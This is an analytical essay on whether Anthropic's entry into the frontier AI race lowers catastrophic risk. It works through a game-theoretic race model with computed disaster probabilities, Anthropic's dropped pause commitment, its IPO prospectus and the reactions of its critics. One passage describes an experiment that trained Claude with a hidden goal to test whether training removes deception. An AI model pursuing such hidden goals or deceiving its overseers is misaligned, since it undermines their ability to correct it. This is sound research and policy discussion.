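The argument needs all five. A lab could be right that others will build advanced AI and still make things worse by joining them.

### Whether others would build it anyway

OpenAI and Google were already training large language models when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, so the first premise was true of at least two companies. It is less clear how fast those companies would have moved without competition from Anthropic. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The paper objects that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. A lab that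 races because it expects its rivals to race may therefore help cause the race it feared.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, objects more simply that a company worried about its unreleased models needs nobody's permission to slow down. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, answered in NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) that Anthropic had slowed down several times, though he didn't say what it had slowed or for how long. He argued that one company's restraint wouldn't relieve the pressure on the whole industry.

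Both can be right. Anthropic is free to slow down alone, but the benefit depends on how its rivals respond.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic has long held that it can't lead on safety through theory alone. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 experiment in which Evan Hubinger's team set out to train a version of Claude with the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to know whether standard training on human feedback would remove the deception. An experiment like this needs a capable model that researchers can retrain.

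A safety-focused lab doesn't necessarily need the most capable model. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about four months. An independent group can therefore run many of the same experiments as a frontier lab, slightly later. The delay would matter most if a dangerous behaviour appeared first in the newest models and those models were already helping to build their successors.

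Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If so, recent models are much more useful for alignment research than earlier ones. This supports working with frontier models now, but it also weakens the case for having competed in 2021, unless the main purpose was to be in a good position later.

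Amodei argues that a responsible lab can influence others by starting a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices. Amodei gives no figures, and he concedes that a lab can get others to improve to some extent without being in the lead.

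### Whether a frontier lab needs customers

Donors paid for OpenAI's first years but couldn't pay for the compute it wanted next. In 2026, Anthropic's customers covered nearly all of its running costs. The third premise therefore has good support for a lab that wants to match the largest ones.

But a lab that sells models to fund its safety research has to keep selling better ones. More than 80% of Anthropic's sales in its most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, many customers would keep using the old models, but others would leave for a rival's newer ones.

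### A model of the race

The last two premises depend on how labs react to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains a simple model of this. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and disaster follows with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety.

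A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows how capable either of them is. If both choose the same safety, each wins half the time. Now one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the half of races it would have won anyway are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/2. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

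*s* × *e* / *µ* = 1/2, so *s* = *µ* / (2 × *e*)

If *µ* and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With *n* teams, *n* replaces the 2 in the formula, and safety can't exceed 1. The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when *µ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
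|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and in these cases a third team makes it more dangerous. More surprisingly, information about capability also adds to the danger, because a team cuts safety to catch up when it learns it is weak, or to stay ahead when it learns its rival is close.

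The model leaves out money. Its teams get their capability by luck, whereas real labs buy much of theirs with revenue. A lab that earns more by skimping on safety can buy more compute for its next AI system, so the real race could be worse than the model predicts. The model also leaves out bankruptcy. A real lab that overspent might drop out, but its rivals could hire its researchers and buy its AI systems.

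It also counts caution only as a disadvantage, although customers pay for some safety. Suppose their payments offset half of the amount by which caution lowers a team's score. The score is then *c* − *s*/2, which has the same effect as doubling *µ*. For two teams with enmity 1, the risk falls from 50% to zero if neither team knows either team's capability, and from 67% to 42% if both teams know both capabilities. This doesn't help with dangers that customers won't pay to avoid.

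Finally, the model has one race and one winner. Real labs overtake each other every few months and can learn from accidents if the early ones are small.

### Whether a careful entrant lowers the risk

In the model, every team is willing to trade safety for a better chance of winning. Suppose instead that one lab commits to a safety level of 0.9 whatever its rivals do. The same method gives the results below if *µ* and *e* are both 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

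| Teams in the race | Safety of the ordinary teams | Careful lab wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary | 0.50 | n/a | 50% |
| One ordinary, one careful | 0.75 | 36% | 20% |
| Three ordinary | 0.33 | n/a | 67% |
| Two ordinary, one careful | 0.47 | 6% | 50% |

If a lab is already in a two-team race, binding itself to caution greatly lowers the risk. Its rival becomes more careful too, because the rival no longer has to take such large risks to win. But if the careful lab joins a race between two ordinary teams, the risk stays at about 50%, because the careful lab hardly ever wins and the extra competition makes the others slightly less careful.

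Greater capability isn't enough for the entrant to succeed unless its advantage is very large. If its capability were 0.4 higher than its rivals' on average, it would win 23% of the time, but they would cut their safety to 0.38 to keep up. The risk would still be about 50%. If the entrant made no binding commitment and competed like the others, the risk would rise to 67%.

These numbers are invented, and in the example the lab can influence its rivals only by competing with them. If rivals copied its safety methods, its entry could reduce the risk. Amodei admits that the strategy creates "a real tension", because a leading lab has more influence but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and thinks even the safety standard Anthropic aims for is far too low.

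Fear of a catastrophe may not slow anyone down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a later model in which players race however large the catastrophe would be, because it would hit all of them. If a lab expects its rivals to go ahead, waiting would mean giving up the prize and still facing the danger. This reasoning is weaker if the lab's waiting would persuade others to wait.

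### The pause commitment Anthropic dropped

Anthropic tried to bind itself in September 2023 with its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. It promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. A version from October 2024 added that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it would have to say so.

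Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that it removed the commitment to pause independently. Anthropic would now consider delaying a model if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of safety goals, and it describes those goals as public targets, not firm commitments. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every lab should do.

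Anthropic argued that if careful labs stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful research. It also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from a determined government. Its last reason was that governments hadn't made the rules it had hoped would bring other labs into line.

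These are serious problems, but critics can answer that Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. The promise would have been easy to keep while Anthropic was ahead or its safeguards were good enough. It mattered for times when rivals were close and safety work was late, which is when the new policy gives Anthropic the most freedom.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, criticised Anthropic's safety policy for always having focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harm, such as chatbots' errors (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). Criminals had already used Claude to help with fraud and malware.

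Defenders of the change can say that an honest, weaker promise is better than a strong one the company would break under pressure. Anthropic later delayed a training run by at least six weeks, though no promise required it. On the day of the listing, Hindustan Times quoted Amodei as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." But rivals and the public can rely much less on a decision that Anthropic is free to reverse. In the race model, the careful lab makes its rival safer only because the rival knows the careful lab will stay careful.

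The fourth premise therefore looks weaker than it did in 2023. Anthropic may still be more careful than its rivals, but it has shown that competition can change what it will promise.

### What Anthropic told investors about pacing

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps to slow AI development. Outside evaluators would get employee-like access to each lab, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei said Anthropic had committed to only the first step on its own, and Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus the same way.

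The prospectus presents using AI to build better AI as central to the business. Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Mint. Mowshowitz summarises the plan as recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

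Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In another passage, quoted by Yeni Safak, Anthropic warns that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. An investor could conclude that Anthropic might lose by moving either too slowly or too fast.

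Five weeks later, Anthropic went slightly further on its own by adopting its 14-day wait, which it may lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Amodei explained Anthropic's pace on the day of its listing by comparing AI to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200. He said Anthropic would drive at 90 and use the rest of its ability to build the model properly (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down isn't enough and the driver has to stop. They disagree mainly about whether a lab can see danger early enough to avoid it.

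### The break with former allies

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that he had done research at both companies over three years and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. On the day of the listing, he spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

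In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. His remark shows that some of the people Anthropic hoped to represent reject its claim to be the safer competitor, but it can't show how common that view is because it covers only people he knows.

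The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing "to build it first", weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". At least 80 people had signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, said Anthropic warned the public about self-improving AI while "boasting to prospective investors" that it was a competitive advantage.

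The prospectus supports Tegmark's claim about competitive advantage, though Anthropic made that claim in a public document. The change to the Responsible Scaling Policy supports the charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but Anthropic announced the change openly, so the statement's word "quietly" is unfair. Mint reports that the Center for AI Safety alleges Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. This lobbying charge is harder to judge because a company can support a law in general and still oppose parts of it, for good or bad reasons.

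The signatories don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead. They include Nate Soares, whose institute wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI progress. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) argues that the statement is so vague that almost anyone could sign it. Some signatories founded or run other AI companies. Oliver Hart, the economist who helped develop the theory of amoral drift, also signed.

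An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company was still trying to show that a lab can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. But the race could become more dangerous even if the company succeeded commercially or rivals copied its safety policy, so neither outcome would settle the dispute.

### Safe Superintelligence

After leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to test an alternative to the third premise. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, to avoid rushing its research to meet product deadlines. It raised $1 billion that September and about $2 billion more in 2025, at a reported valuation of $32 billion.

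That $3 billion would pay for about four weeks of Anthropic's compute at the third-quarter rate. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said comparisons with larger labs were misleading because those labs spend much of their compute on customers. He has a point, but $3 billion would still cover only about three months of Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal compute at the rate of the first half of 2026. Safe Superintelligence would need to find a much cheaper way to build advanced AI or raise far more money.

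Safe Superintelligence has no customers, so it has no revenue to fall back on if investors lose patience. Investors can judge the company only by its people and the research it shows them, which made co-founder Daniel Gross's departure for Meta more serious. Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that the company might change its plan, partly because releasing AI gradually could help people prepare for it. A lab can rely on investors instead of selling products for a few years, but it still has to convince them that they will eventually make a lot of money.

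### Nonprofits and public money

Nonprofit research groups avoid making that promise by taking donations. METR, which tests AI models, received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a programme that brings donors together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, set out to raise $6 million in late 2025. Together the two sums come to about $23 million, which Anthropic spends on compute in a little over five hours.

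A small group can still have influence. METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace in a year gave outsiders independent evidence about the speed of the race. But METR needed Anthropic to agree to give it access. A nonprofit without its own frontier model can study only those that are public or whose owners grant it access.

Donors can also disappear, as the FTX donors did in 2022. Many likely funders of AI safety now own Anthropic shares. A group that criticises the company might upset its own future donors, and a fall in the share price would reduce what they could give.

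Governments have much more money. Britain gave the team that became its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023, about the cost of one day of Anthropic's compute in late 2026. That is enough to test other developers' models but not to build competing ones. A wealthy country could afford more. Anthropic's research, training and internal compute cost at least $12 billion a year at its early 2026 rate, roughly half the annual budget of NASA, the US space agency.

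A public lab would have no shareholders, but politicians would decide its budget and could choose its leaders. In the United States it would answer to a president who, according to AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX". It might also face pressure to do the military work that Anthropic refused. If private labs carried on, a public lab would add another competitor.

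### Limits for every lab

A limit on every lab would remove the fear that careful labs will lose to less careful ones. In June 2026 Anthropic said AI labs, itself included, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors, according to Scientific American. OpenAI representatives later told reporters they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, AP reported.

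Competitors that agree to restrict their products may break competition law, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told AP that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, such as military AI that already helps kill people.

Lifland thinks limits within the United States would be too weak, because making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have US labs resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the world would lose its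 benefits.

Both plans need a way to check that other countries are complying. Clark told NPR that the United States and the Soviet Union talked about nuclear weapons despite their rivalry. Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing, although frontier training needs large numbers of chips.

Compute contracts would cause problems during a pause even if every lab agreed to it. After its listing, Anthropic had enough cash to pay for its signed contracts through two years without growth. OpenAI was already burning cash and struggling to complete a funding round, and might need help from investors or suppliers to survive a long pause. It would therefore have more reason to oppose one. A legal ban on training might excuse either lab from its contracts, depending on their wording.

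### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

In the race model, this would turn three teams into two and cut the risk from 67% to 50% when enmity is 1 and no team knows its own or its rivals' capability. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and is close enough to success. Anthropic is a less obvious candidate than it might seem, because its founders left OpenAI partly out of distrust of its leaders. During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, its board reportedly approached Amodei about merging the two companies, and he declined.

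Keeping the promise would also cost OpenAI far more now than in 2018, when it was a charity with no outside shareholders. If it stopped competing now, customers would leave, its shares would lose most of their value and its suppliers would still expect payment. Employees with valuable shares would have a strong financial reason to argue that the rival wasn't safe enough or close enough.

Labs could reduce that conflict by agreeing on terms in advance. The lab that stopped might receive shares in the one that continued, so its staff and investors would lose less by keeping the promise. In the model, this would lower the enmity between teams and make both more careful even before either stopped. Competition authorities would have to allow the deal, and each lab would have to sign while it still thought it might win.
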